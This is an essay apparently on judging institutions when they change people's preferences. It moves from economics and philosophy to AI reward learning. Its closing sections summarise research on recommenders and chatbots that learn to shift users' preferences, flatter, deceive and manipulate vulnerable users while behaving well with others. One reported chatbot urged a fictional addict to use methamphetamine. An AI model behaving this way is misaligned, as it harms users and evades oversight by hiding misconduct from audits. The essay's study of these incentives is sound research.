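Rosa's case is harder because her meta-preferences may change along with her preferences. At first, the thought of becoming someone who hardly misses her neighbours would have upset her. Ten years later, she may be glad to depend on them less and think her younger self was rather too fond of gossip. Von Weizsäcker makes the general criticism that economists who rely on meta-preferences treat them as fixed, which brings back the assumption they were trying to avoid. Asking Rosa which meta-preferences she would prefer to have doesn't help,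 because hiring could have changed her answer to that too.

Albert and Hahnel put more trust in foresight. They think economists should study people who know how their choices will change their tastes and choose with this in mind, as someone might take piano lessons to enjoy concerts later. Pollak accepted that such people's choices would be a proper basis for judging their welfare, but doubted that people foresee the effects of their habits. Even with perfect foresight, Rosa would have to decide how much her future view of suppers should matter to her now. Her decision would show how she weighs the two views at that moment, as someone who grew up with sharing.

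In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), B. Douglas Bernheim and colleagues go further and suppose that people partly choose what to value. In their model, a person adopts a worldview that shapes how she judges her experiences. She judges the future partly by her current worldview and partly by the one she expects to have, and the balance depends on how flexible her mindset is. If Rosa chose to stop caring about suppers, a defender of hiring could argue that her new preference is as much her own as any other choice she makes and deserves the same respect.

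That is a fair reply to anyone who describes workers as passive victims of the labour market. But people choose a worldview with some idea of the life they will lead. In a village with two suppers a season, a person who lives for suppers will often be disappointed, so Rosa has a reason to care about something else. Under sharing she would have had no such reason. Like the fox, she has adjusted her preferences to what is available, though she did so deliberately and the fox did so without noticing. Her choice may be a wise way to make the best of hiring, but it does not show that hiring was better than sharing.

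The philosopher Spohn, in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, gives a reason to doubt that any rule of this kind can be right in every case. He describes decisions in which a person expects her preferences to change, and tells two stories about each one. The options and preferences are the same in both stories, but a different choice seems reasonable in each.

Rosa's four scores could also be the same whether she discovers books during her quiet evenings and gradually finds the suppers dull by comparison, or her employer dismisses workers who are seen at suppers and she comes to despise them out of fear of attending. Many people would go by her later preferences in the first case and her earlier ones in the second, but a rule that uses only the scores has to give the same answer to both. To treat the cases differently, we have to know how her preferences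 changed and judge, by some standard other than those preferences, whether that was an acceptable way to change them.

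## Defending or limiting markets without fixed preferences

Some economists and philosophers accept that markets shape preferences and stop looking for the right preference ranking to judge markets by. They defend or limit markets by another standard, such as the freedom to trade or what people are able to do with their lives. An older dispute between the economists John Kenneth Galbraith and Friedrich Hayek shows why they need another standard.

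### Demons and novels

In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) imagines a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. If the demons came from elsewhere, it would make sense to find him the goods. But if he had bred the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them up further, he might be better off with fewer demons. Galbraith thought rich countries were in this position because their firms, in making goods, also create the wants for them, partly through advertising and partly because people want what they see their neighbours enjoying. He called this the dependence effect.

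Galbraith thought a society could have a good case for satisfying frivolous or even immoral wants, provided that satisfying them was not what created them. His formal conclusion was only that economists can no longer assume that higher production makes people better off, because people may have more goods and correspondingly more wants. He also made the bolder claim that a want is not very urgent if advertising can create it, whereas a hungry man does not have to be told that he needs food.

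Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, rejected the claim that wants are unimportant if people learn them from others. He agreed that people learn nearly all their wants this way, except perhaps those for food, shelter and sex. Nobody would want novels if nobody had ever written one. But it does not follow that novels have little value, or that a pupil's love of poetry is unimportant because she learned it from a teacher.

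Hayek also denied that producers determine what people want. Each firm tries to, but so do its rivals, and people are influenced much more by one another's example than by any single firm. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could decide what its customers want.

Hayek was right that the origin of a want does not make it unimportant. An economist therefore can't dismiss Rosa's later liking for quiet evenings just because she acquired it under hiring, or her earlier love of suppers just because she acquired it under sharing. If both wants matter, we still don't know which regime is better for her. Hayek's example of novels is persuasive because most of his readers already think that a life with novels is better than a life without them. That judgement is about novels and doesn't come from the readers' preferences. The same argument would apply to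 a craving for sweets, but fewer people would think that acquiring the craving was a gain.

His point about producers doesn't give us a way to rank the regimes either. No farmer in the village set out to make Rosa care less about suppers, but her ranking changed anyway. Satz's charge of circularity doesn't depend on anyone intending the change.

### Whatever people may turn out to want

The economist Robert Sugden defends markets without using preference rankings. Sugden (2004), in *The Opportunity Criterion*, responded to evidence that people often have no consistent ranking, and proposed judging economic systems by the opportunities they give people. His *Disengaging liberalism from rationality* describes an experiment by Jack Knetsch in which some participants received a coffee mug and others a chocolate bar. When Knetsch offered a swap, 89% of those with a mug and 90% of those with chocolate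 kept what they had. Many of them would apparently have preferred whichever one they had received. Sugden sees no reason to think that each participant had a true underlying preference between the two.

Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, explains that Sugden's criterion ranks sets of options, not outcomes. A person does better by this criterion whenever she gains options and loses none, even if she does not know which of the new options she will want.

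Sugden and Ben McQuillin proved a theorem about how markets perform by this standard. Suppose a stall buys and sells apples and pears for one coin each. The theorem assumes only that neither Ana nor Ben would want a deal if another available deal brought the same fruit and more money. Ana wouldn't want to give Ben three apples for two pears, because at the stall she could sell three apples for three coins, buy two pears and keep a coin. For the same reason, Ben wouldn't want to give her three pears for two apples. If they swapped evenly, each could make the same exchange at the stall. So the market already offers them every swap that both might want.

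This argument is close to the proof of the first welfare theorem, but it does not use anyone's ranking of apples and pears. Ana could prefer apples on Monday and pears on Tuesday, for no reason, and the argument would work on both days. If enough people changed their minds, prices would change, and the same reasoning would apply at the new prices. *How the market responds to dynamically inconsistent preferences* extends the result to an economy in which people can store goods and their preferences change over time. It finds that competitive markets still give people as much opportunity as possible, by in effect letting a person's earlier and later selves trade with each other.

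Rosa's two rankings are therefore no problem for Sugden. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden describes a person who regards her future preferences as her own, even if she can't predict them and would not choose them now. She wants to be able to get what she wants when she wants it. She can buy poetry after spending years cultivating a taste for it, or buy a bun on a whim.

Sugden also denies that an opportunity is worth less when a seller created the want. Suppose a tired traveller with a delayed flight smells cinnamon buns and buys one. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller think the bakery is taking advantage of a weak moment. Sugden thinks its owners have correctly predicted what delayed travellers tend to want and where they will want it, and sell it there. The smell helps to create the desire, but he points out that politicians, journalists, preachers and scientists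 also do more than state facts to persuade people. He defends such methods only when they do not deceive anyone.

The smoker who worked up from half a pack to three packs a day is a harder case. He could buy what he wanted at every step, so by Sugden's criterion the market served him well throughout. He may now want to be unable to buy cigarettes, but the market is bad at supplying that, because even if one firm promises never to sell him any, another will as soon as he changes his mind. Sugden accepts that some people want constraints like this and that his criterion may need amending for them, though he considers such cases exceptional. In *Paternalism and entrepreneurship*, he also acknowledges that entrepreneurs do not respond to the preferences people have when they plan their lives. He may be right that most shopping raises no such problem, but tobacco and alcohol are large markets,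 and a person's plans for her life seem at least as much her own as what she wants when she shops.

Other critics think Sugden needs a richer idea of what people care about, or a less drastic response to inconsistent choices. *Taking psychology seriously*, a paper on his criterion that draws on self-determination theory, calls his proposal a step in the right direction but insufficient. Thoma argues that economists can still compare some outcomes by what people choose. She defends Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's method, which discards clearly mistaken choices and then ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. The method would work for many inconsistent shoppers, but not for Rosa, whose earlier and later choices conflict although neither is a mistake.

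### Options that a market removes

Sugden's theorem is about exchanges of goods, but opening a market can also take away opportunities that were never for sale. The five families who shared childcare all gained the option of paying for a nursery, but most lost the option of a childcare circle that worked. This is Hirsch's commercialization effect, and the theorem doesn't cover it because a place in a circle of neighbours is not a good that one person can buy.

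Satz points out that when many poor families send their children to work, adult wages fall, and it becomes almost impossible for other poor parents to keep their children at home. A ban on child labour takes away one option and gives these parents another. Satz (2023), in *Democracy & "Noxious" Markets*, describes the same process in health insurance. If people are free to go without it, the healthiest leave, the price rises for everyone who remains, and so more people leave. She concludes that closing off an option can make everybody better off.

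In such cases, each regime offers an option that the other lacks. Hiring offers Rosa more coins, and sharing offers her more suppers. A rule that only recognises gains without losses therefore can't rank them. Sugden could argue that the chance of higher pay is worth more than the chance of frequent suppers, but he would then need some way to value options. If he used Rosa's preferences, he would have to decide which of her rankings to use.

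A defender of markets can reply that Rosa never had a right to the suppers. They depended on her neighbours having free evenings, and her neighbours have decided to do something else. The Adamses stopped giving their own Saturdays when they left the childcare circle, but they took nothing that belonged to the Evanses. On this view, a market is good because people should be free to make agreements with one another, whatever they want and however they came to want it. This defence avoids Satz's charge of circularity.

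I think this is a good reason not to ban the nursery. Its implications for labour markets are less clear. Smith thought markets made people freer because a tradesman with a thousand customers does not depend on any one of them, whereas a feudal tenant depended on his lord. Satz agrees, but points out that a worker usually finds it harder to replace her employer than the employer finds it to replace her. Losing a job can also disrupt her whole family. She is free to sign the contract, but she may then depend on her employer much more than the tradesman depends on any customer.

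The defence also assumes that people own what they are selling, and what they own depends on the regime. Satz argues that a voter does not fully own her vote, because voting is how a society makes decisions together. Someone who says that people should be free to sell their votes first has to show that the votes are theirs to sell. Someone who defends a parent's freedom to sell a child's labour likewise has to show that the labour is the parent's to sell.

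### Schools and governments shape wants too

Defenders of markets can also point out that every other institution shapes preferences. Hayek noted that public schools try to give children a taste for literature and even employ writers to help. An article in Mises Daily, a publication of a free-market institute, claims that Galbraith's dependence effect is strongest in government, citing an American poster that urged people to buy war bonds. Governments plainly create some wants, whether or not they create more than advertisers do. Bans shape people too, as the village's old ban on hiring may have shaped Rosa.

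This reply defeats one argument against markets, which is that an official should decide instead because markets shape what people want. Life under the official's rules would also shape what people want, and there is no neutral regime in which they could form their preferences before choosing among the others.

But the reply does not rescue the original justification. Where the rankings conflict, defenders of markets and defenders of planning are equally unable to claim that their system gives people more of what they want. Markets therefore lose this advantage over planning, and the reply gives no other reason to prefer them.

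Institutions also differ in how they shape people and in what people can do about it. Satz uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit", leaving for another supplier, and "voice", complaining or voting to change the current one. Markets do better on exit, because a shopper who dislikes a company's products can go elsewhere, while a pupil usually has to attend some school. But voters can debate and change what schools teach, and the pin workers never got a vote on how to divide their work.

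Giving people an exit can also make voice less effective. Satz cites Susanna Loeb's research on school funding systems in which the state gives every district the same amount per pupil and lets districts add their own money. Parents in rich districts, who can pay for most of what they want themselves, then have less reason to vote for a generous state grant. If the grant falls, pupils in poor districts lose, even though their parents keep the right to vote and to spend more. More ways to leave therefore do not always give people more control over the institutions that form them.

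### What people are able to do

Amartya Sen argues that we should judge how well off people are by their capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be, such as being well nourished, reading, or taking part in community life. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may eat the same amount, but only the person who fasts could have eaten more. Capabilities also differ from goods, because a person who cannot walk may need much more money than other people to get around equally well.

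Sen's standard does not change when a regime teaches people to want less. If a woman who has never learned to read stops minding, she is more satisfied but no more able to read. Sen can therefore say that she lacks something without deciding whether her earlier or later preferences are the right ones. He can also say that a hundredth kind of breakfast cereal adds little to anybody's life, a judgment that Sugden's criterion alone can't support.

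Satz builds on Sen's distinction between people's interest in their overall good and their interest in having a say in matters that affect it. A kind dictator could keep everyone well fed and healthy without giving them any say. Satz holds that everyone has a basic interest in a minimum of both.

This standard gives clear answers about regimes that leave people hungry, illiterate or powerless. It is less helpful for Rosa, who eats well and has some friends and some money under both regimes. To say which is better, we would have to decide how much being able to spend time with neighbours matters compared with being able to buy things, and people who grew up under different regimes may disagree about that too. Sen has generally preferred to leave such weights to public discussion instead of fixing them in advance. One could object that a standard with no answer for Rosa is not much use, but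 perhaps neither life is better for her, in which case a standard that always ranked one above the other would be wrong.

### Satz's test for noxious markets

Satz asks the narrower question of which markets are bad enough to need regulating or closing, which she calls noxious markets. Her test has four parts, two about the conditions in which people trade and two about the results.

| What Satz looks for | What it means | Example |
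|---|---|---|
| Weak agency | People lack important information, or others trade on their behalf | Parents send a child out to work |
| Vulnerability | Someone is so desperate, or has so few alternatives, that she would accept almost any terms | A very poor person sells something for far less than it is worth |
| Extreme harm to individuals | The market leaves someone without a minimum of well-being or control over her life | In a famine in Bangladesh, poor people could not afford rice |
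| Extreme harm to society | The market undermines people's ability to deal with one another as equals | Rich people buy poor people's votes |

A market can be noxious under Satz's test because it does very badly on one part or fairly badly on several. She applies the test to a memo by the economist Larry Summers, which argued that rich countries could pay poor ones to take their toxic waste and that both would gain. Satz replies that poor countries bargain from a weak position, and that corrupt governments may take the money while other people live beside the waste. Some of those people could fall ill, as could later generations, who never agreed to the trade. The trade looks Pareto efficient only if we treat each country as a single person.

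Vote trading harms society almost entirely, rather than the people who trade. The economist James Tobin remarked that any good graduate student could prove that buying and selling votes would benefit both sides. Someone who doesn't plan to vote gets money, and someone who cares about the result gets another vote. But if such trades were common, the rich would have far more power than the poor. Satz adds that one reason for secret ballots is to make these deals unenforceable, since the buyer can't check how the seller voted.

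Satz's test does not depend on which preferences people have, so it can be applied to a regime that changes them. If the village's farms are about equally rich and nobody depends on a single employer, hiring is not noxious, even though it changed how Rosa values suppers. Hiring for the pin factory may well be noxious if Smith was right about what the work did to people, because Satz objects to markets that make people docile or servile. Only some changes in preference are objectionable by her standard, which seems better than treating every change as damage.

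Some research supports Satz's concern about work. In the 1960s, Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba studied workers in five countries and found that those whose employers asked for their opinions were more confident that they could influence government. Confident people may also be more likely to get jobs where they are consulted, so the finding does not prove that the work made them more confident. If it did, reforms could address the problem without ending the labour market. Satz suggests stronger unions, seats for workers on company boards, and worker-owned firms.

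Satz does not say exactly how vulnerable someone must be before a market becomes noxious, and she accepts that people will weigh the parts of her test differently. Banning a noxious market may also make things worse. Some economists argue that certain families need their children's wages to survive, and kidneys are still sold illegally despite a ban. Satz often prefers to give people more information, money or another way of getting what they need, and to ban a market only when these remedies would not protect people's equal standing.

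### The objection of paternalism

Anyone who blocks a trade that both sides want seems to claim to know their interests better than they do. Thoma describes an ideal, common among economists, of deferring to each person's view of what is good for her. She notes that we can accept this ideal without believing people are always right about their own good, because we may value their autonomy or doubt anyone else knows better. This objection to blocking trades therefore applies to Satz and Sen even if their judgements about people's lives are correct.

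Satz's remarks on education illustrate the conflict. She says money cannot make up for an adult's lack of schooling, even if the adult would now prefer the money, because money does not enable her to serve competently on a jury or take part in politics. Satz may be right, but her argument will not much comfort a woman who needs the money and does not want to serve on a jury.

Her better answer is that many restrictions protect people from one another rather than from themselves. She discusses a version of the *Titanic* in which passengers can buy cheaper tickets without a place in a lifeboat. She does not think the danger to a willing passenger is a strong reason to forbid this. But if people could give up their places, employers could require their staff to travel on these tickets, and in an emergency some passengers would have to push others out of the boats. A law that guarantees everyone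 a place protects staff from that demand.

This answer works well for votes, child labour and limits on working hours, where one person's agreement affects what others have to accept. It works less well for an adult who understands what pin-making will do to him and wants the job for its high pay. Democracy may suffer if thousands of people do such work, but his own decision makes almost no difference. Shorter hours or evening classes might protect his abilities while letting him keep the job, but closing the factory for the sake of his character would be hard to justify to him.

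The objection is weaker when a rule will affect people who have not yet formed their preferences. Suppose the village is deciding whether to allow hiring for the next generation. The children have no view yet about coins and suppers, and they will form one under whichever rule the village adopts. Allowing hiring does not defer to their preferences any more than forbidding it does. But their parents already have preferences and must also live under the rule, so the village can't ignore those preferences. A government could also easily abuse this reasoning to justify almost any scheme for producing contented citizens. That is a good reason to prefer rules that leave the children able to change them later.

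### Where judgements about capabilities come from

A sceptic may suspect that appealing to capabilities only moves the problem from preferences to judgements about which capabilities matter. People who grew up with hiring may think being able to earn your own living is essential, while people who grew up with sharing may think the same of being able to rely on your neighbours. If a regime shapes these judgements, each regime might again look best by the standards of the people who grew up under it.

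This is partly true. Satz relies on the British social theorist T. H. Marshall, who wrote that citizens have a right to live by "the standards prevailing in the society". Those standards depend partly on the society's institutions. Satz also acknowledges that conventions affect what people find degrading. Many Americans would dislike a market in places in a cinema queue, because waiting your turn has come to stand for equality. Life insurance once horrified people, but hardly anyone minds it now.

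But judgements about capabilities, unlike preferences, are true or false. If Rosa used to prefer suppers and now prefers coins, she was not wrong either time. If two villagers disagree about whether pin-making leaves a man unable to follow a political argument, at least one of them is wrong, and they can find out by talking to some pin-makers, even if growing up next to the factory shaped one villager's view. Similarly, a child who learns arithmetic at a state school has good reason to believe it, even though the state arranged for her to learn it.

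Evidence can show what the pin-maker is unable to do, but not how much that matters compared with his wages. This limit may make little difference for the worst harms, since people from very different regimes agree that it is bad to starve or to live at another person's mercy. Satz's test depends mostly on such harms, so it is less exposed to the sceptic's argument than a complete ranking of regimes would be. Her commitment to equal standing is more exposed. In a strict hierarchy, people at the bottom may have learned to think that deference is proper, and people at the top will seldom correct them. Satz can show the people at the bottom which decisions they are shut out of, but she still has to persuade them that they ought to have a say.

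## Learning values from people whom the system influences

Satz can leave her test for noxious markets somewhat vague, because people will apply it case by case and argue about the results. But developers who train an AI system need a reward function, so they have to decide whose preferences it represents and at what time. Many make this choice without noticing, and the system can then change the preferences they chose.

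### From choices to a reward function

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to give answers that people like. She shows people pairs of answers and records which one they pick. She then fits a reward function, which scores each answer, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people pick one answer over the other. In the most common version, the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that someone picks answer A over answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is A's score minus B's. People pick A 50% of the time if the gap is 0, 73% if it is 1, and 88% if it is 2. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

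This method assumes that people have fixed scores in their heads and sometimes make mistakes. Carroll and colleagues consider this description of people plainly wrong. Applied to chess, for example, the method can lead to the conclusion that a weak player is trying to lose. It also mixes up what people want with what they believe and how they feel when they choose.

Influence adds an error that more data cannot remove. Suppose that new users pick short answers over long ones 73% of the time, but after some months with a chatbot that writes at length, they pick the long ones 73% of the time. If a developer pools equal amounts of data from both periods, each kind is picked half the time, so her reward function scores them equally, although users had a clear preference in both periods. If she uses only the newest data, she finds a clear preference for long answers, but the chatbot helped to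 produce it. She can't detect this influence from the newest data alone, because they would look the same if users had always preferred long answers.

Some researchers doubt that people have a fixed reward function to find. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) suggest that people mostly act by asking "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" and answering from patterns absorbed from their culture. Their tastes form in the process. If this is right, a learned reward function may still predict people's choices for a while, but it summarises habits that can change when a person spends an hour a day with a chatbot.

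### A model with a changing reward function

Researchers usually describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in a state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state *s′*. A reward function R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) scores the step. The system learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total score over a number of steps called the horizon.

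Carroll and colleagues add the person to this description. They write θ (theta) for her cognitive state, which includes everything in her that affects how she would score an action. Their model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person
- A, the actions open to the system
- T(*s′*, θ′ given *s*, θ, *a*), the chance that an action leads to a particular new state of the world and a particular new cognitive state
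- R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s′*), a separate reward function for each cognitive state

The fourth part lets the system change the person just as it changes the world. The fifth lets her judge an action from any cognitive state, including one she is not in at the time. For example, a sober man can judge a bartender who keeps serving him when he is drunk, and he may judge the bartender differently while drunk. Each step therefore has one score for each possible cognitive state, and the model does not specify which score counts. This doesn't matter if one policy is best by every reward function. If no policy is, the situation is what Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous.

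A change in θ may be only a change of belief, like Ana's when she learned about the apple grower's spray. Carroll and colleagues agree that this should not normally count as a change in the reward function, but they count it anyway because existing methods can't reliably separate beliefs from preferences. Their results therefore apply to deceiving people and putting them in a good mood, as well as to changing what they want.

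An engineer can always treat θ as part of the state of the world and use a single reward function that depends on it, but she still has to choose which goal that function should express for a changing person. Carroll and colleagues prove that for any way of scoring a whole history, there is an ordinary Markov decision process with the same best policies. The state records everything that has happened so far, and the only reward is the score of the whole history, given at the end. Ordinary training methods can therefore, in principle, pursue any goal she chooses.

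### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If the system does nothing, he returns to his original outlook or keeps it.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob's score for the step | 10 | −100 |
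| Changed Bob's score for the step | −100 | 100 |

Original Bob never wants to see the theories, even at times when he would believe them. Changed Bob always wants to see them, so no policy is best for both.

Suppose the developer scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step, a method Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. When the system first shows Bob a conspiracy theory, he still has his original preferences and scores the step −100. By the second step he is a conspiracy theorist, so he scores that step and every later one 100.

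| Number of steps | Total if the system does nothing | Total if it always shows theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

From three steps onwards, influencing Bob increases the reward, so real-time reward has an influence incentive. This means that every best policy changes how Bob's preferences develop, compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. The definition includes changes the system does not intend, such as side effects.

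Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained to maximise long-run engagement come close to using real-time reward. Each click comes from the user as he is at that moment, when earlier recommendations may already have changed his preferences.

A defender of real-time reward who argues that changing Bob is right, because changed Bob gains more than original Bob loses, must assume that the two Bobs' points are worth the same. We cannot learn this from their choices, just as we could not from Rosa's. If we multiply both of original Bob's scores by five, influence is worthwhile only from the thirteenth step, and if we multiply them by ten, it is never worthwhile. Asking the two Bobs how strongly they feel would not settle the question either. If original Bob knew how the system used his answers, he could report a score of −10,000 to protect himself, and changed Bob could respond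 with a bigger number.

Real-time reward can even favour an action that both versions of a person reject. Suppose an honest answer is worth 5 points to Ana and flattery is worth 0. Flattery also puts her in a good mood for the next step, when she scores everything 20 points higher, so an honest answer gets 25 and flattery 20. She prefers honesty in either mood. But over three steps, three honest answers score 15 in total, while flattering her twice and then answering honestly scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The numbers come from an abstract example by Carroll and colleagues, who take it as a further reason to doubt real-time reward. It seems to me their strongest reason, because Ana's preferences in the two moods agree, so a better compromise between them would not fix the problem.

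### How far ahead the system plans

Bob's case suggests that influence becomes more attractive as the horizon gets longer. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect for real-time reward, under the following conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and every action has a certain result.
- The person has two possible reward functions, and she starts with the first.
- She gets the second only if the system takes a particular influencing action, in a state that it can reach.
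- She can never go back to the first.
- After she has changed, some policy earns a higher average score per step, by her new reward function, than any policy can earn by her old one without changing her.

If all these conditions hold, then for any sufficiently long horizon, every best policy changes her, because the loss from influencing her is fixed while the gain continues. In Bob's case, the first step loses 110 points compared with doing nothing, and each later step gains 90, so two later steps are enough to make up the loss. Strictly, the theorem does not cover Bob, because he recovers when the system stops, but the arithmetic is the same. The last condition also compares the scores of two different cognitive states, so the question of whether their points are worth the same applies to the theorem too.

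Shortening a system's planning horizon removes some incentives to influence people, because a system that plans one step ahead gains nothing from a change whose benefit comes ten steps later. But it can create other incentives. A system that plans one step ahead chooses a misleading headline that gets a click today, even if the reader trusts the site less tomorrow. Planning further ahead may lead it to avoid the headline. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait. They also construct a case in which influence is a bad policy over five steps, the best policy over any horizon from six to fifteen steps, and a bad policy again from sixteen.

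It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016, YouTube's recommender picked videos by how long it predicted the user would keep watching in that session. It chose one video at a time and did not plan a sequence. But it learned to make these predictions from sessions in which an earlier version had chosen the later videos. When engineers retrain such a system on new sessions, it learns which first videos lead to long sessions given how it now chooses the later ones, and its choices improve again. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as planning for the whole session. They add that real recommenders are messier than this, and that nobody has yet worked out how much this weakens the effect.

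### Keeping to the preferences people started with

Perhaps the developer should measure Bob's preferences once, at the start, and score every step by them, even if they later change. The system would then seem to gain nothing by changing him. Carroll and colleagues call this "initial reward". Developers come close to it when they learn a reward function first and then train a system to maximise it over long conversations.

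This works for Bob if the developer measures his preferences before he has seen any conspiracy theories. If she measures them afterwards, the policy that best satisfies them is to keep showing him the theories, although he would recover if the system did nothing. If he lost his belief by chance, the best policy would be to bring it back. This is lock-in, in which the system keeps a person's preferences as they were when the developer measured them. Measuring again each month does not help, because if the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will say each time that he wants more conspiracy theories.

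Lock-in can also stop people from discovering that they like something. Carroll and colleagues describe a version of the video game *Overcooked* in which a robot and a human player make soup together. The player comes to enjoy whichever task she does. At first she cares only about carrying plates, but after putting one onion in a pot she would like both tasks equally. If the robot maximises her initial reward, it has an incentive to block her way to the onions, even when using them would raise the team's score. If it maximises her real-time reward, it instead has an incentive to block the plates until she starts on the onions, because each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes onions has more to enjoy.

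Optimizing initial reward can also lead a system to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it. Scored by his initial preferences, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there, even though every step then scores −10 by his new preferences. The best policy would be the same however low that score was, so initial reward puts no limit on how unhappy the system may make him.

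Some people would side with Derek's earlier self, since he knew poetry might make him miserable and wanted it anyway. I find this fairly persuasive for the assistant's first push, but much less so after ten years, when he has changed his mind and the assistant is still urging him on.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system whose users' cognitive states can change. In the table, rₜ(θ) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ would give to step *t*. The person starts in state θ₀, is in state θₜ at step *t*, and ends in state θₕ. Σ sums over all steps, and the system maximises the expected value of the total.

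| Objective | What the system maximises | Reason for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ rₜ(θₜ) | Each moment matters most to the person living through it | It pays to turn Bob into someone who gives higher scores |
| Final reward | Σ rₜ(θₕ) | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing, so changing Bob pays even over a single step, by 100 to 10 |
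| Initial reward | Σ rₜ(θ₀) | Changing the person should bring no gain | Lock-in, and misery for Derek |
| Natural-shifts reward | Σ rₜ(θ), averaged over the states θ that the person might have been in at step *t* if the system had done nothing | People change anyway, so the system should follow the changes they would have gone through without it | It gives up on helping people to develop better than they would have alone, and it still pushes Derek into poetry |
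| Constrained real-time reward | Σ rₜ(θₜ), but only among policies under which the person's cognitive states develop exactly as if the system had done nothing | With influence ruled out, the system can safely serve the person from moment to moment | It rules out good influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | rₜ(θₜ) for the current step alone | The system cannot plan to profit from a later change | It still favours clickbait, and the system is less capable |
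| Privileged reward | Σ rₜ(θ*), where the designer chooses θ* | One set of preferences is the right one | Somebody has to say which, and the system may still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | No single total: the policy must do at least as well as inaction by every reachable reward function, and no other such policy may be better by one of them and as good by the rest | Whoever the person becomes, she will not wish that the system had done nothing | It may permit only inaction |

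Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train a chatbot, resembles final reward because people rate an answer after reading it. If the answer flattered or misled them, they rate it in the state it left them in. The method also resembles myopic reward because each rating covers a single answer. Carroll and colleagues warn that these comparisons are rough, since developers combine ratings from many people in many different states.

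Several of these objectives correspond to rules that economists and philosophers have proposed for judging changed preferences. ParetoUD (short for "Pareto" and "unambiguous desirability") resembles the before-and-after agreement test but is stricter. It takes into account every state that the person could reach under some policy, including states she never enters.

Inaction always passes this test, because a policy only has to do at least as well as inaction. In Bob's case nothing else passes, because if a policy shows him a conspiracy theory at even one step, original Bob scores that step −100 instead of 10, and the policy does worse than inaction by his reward function. The test can permit other policies when the person's possible selves agree on something. In another example by Carroll and colleagues, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Undecided Taylor, cook Taylor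 and teacher Taylor all think that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career.

Such agreement is probably rare outside simple examples, because every reachable self has a veto. Suppose a maths tutor could teach a girl well, but could also humiliate her until she hated maths so much that she would rather have had no lessons. The humiliated girl is a reachable self, and her reward function ranks good lessons below no lessons, so good lessons fail the test even if nobody would ever humiliate her. Consulting only the selves that good lessons could produce would avoid this, but then if a system won people over, their approval would count in its favour.

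Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system can do nothing unambiguously good, its developers should think about whether to build it. This advice is reasonable for Bob's system but not for the maths lessons, which the girl should have.

They also give a reason to doubt that a better formula would solve the problem. In their example, Diana is tired, scrolling through bad news on the couch, and does not want her AI personal trainer to bother her. If it nudges her to exercise, she becomes energetic and is glad of the nudge. Her scores are the same as Bob's, so any objective that uses only the scores must treat the two alike, although many people would accept the trainer's nudge but not the other system's influence on Bob. Spohn makes the same point with his pairs of stories about preference change.

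One could reply that the model leaves something out, such as whether the system told the truth, and that a fuller description would distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that developers could include everything relevant for a system that talks to millions of people about any topic. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people usually find acceptable ways to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

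### Tests on simulated users

Examples like Bob's show that an incentive exists, but not that a system trained in practice would find the policy. Two studies used simulated users to test whether one would.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2022) tested recommenders on simulated users. This let them know the users' true preferences and how recommendations changed them, which nobody knows for real users. They trained a model on records of past behaviour to infer the users' preferences and predict how a new recommender would shift them. Recommenders trained for long-run engagement shifted preferences in ways that made the users easier to satisfy. The researchers then defined certain shifts as safe, such as those that would have happened without the system's interference. When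 they penalised departures from these safe shifts, the recommenders avoided shifting preferences in this way and still got engagement.

The study shows that ordinary training can find the policy if real users are as easy to shift as the simulated ones, but it does not show that they are. Two years later, Carroll and colleagues still called it an open question whether real recommenders learn to exert harmful long-term influence.

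In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to get good ratings from simulated users, in settings such as therapy and booking travel. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded such behaviour. In one conversation, a therapy chatbot told a fictional recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the week. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily have missed the manipulation.

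Extra safety training, and using another language model to filter out bad answers during training, helped in some settings but backfired in others, where they led to subtler manipulation.

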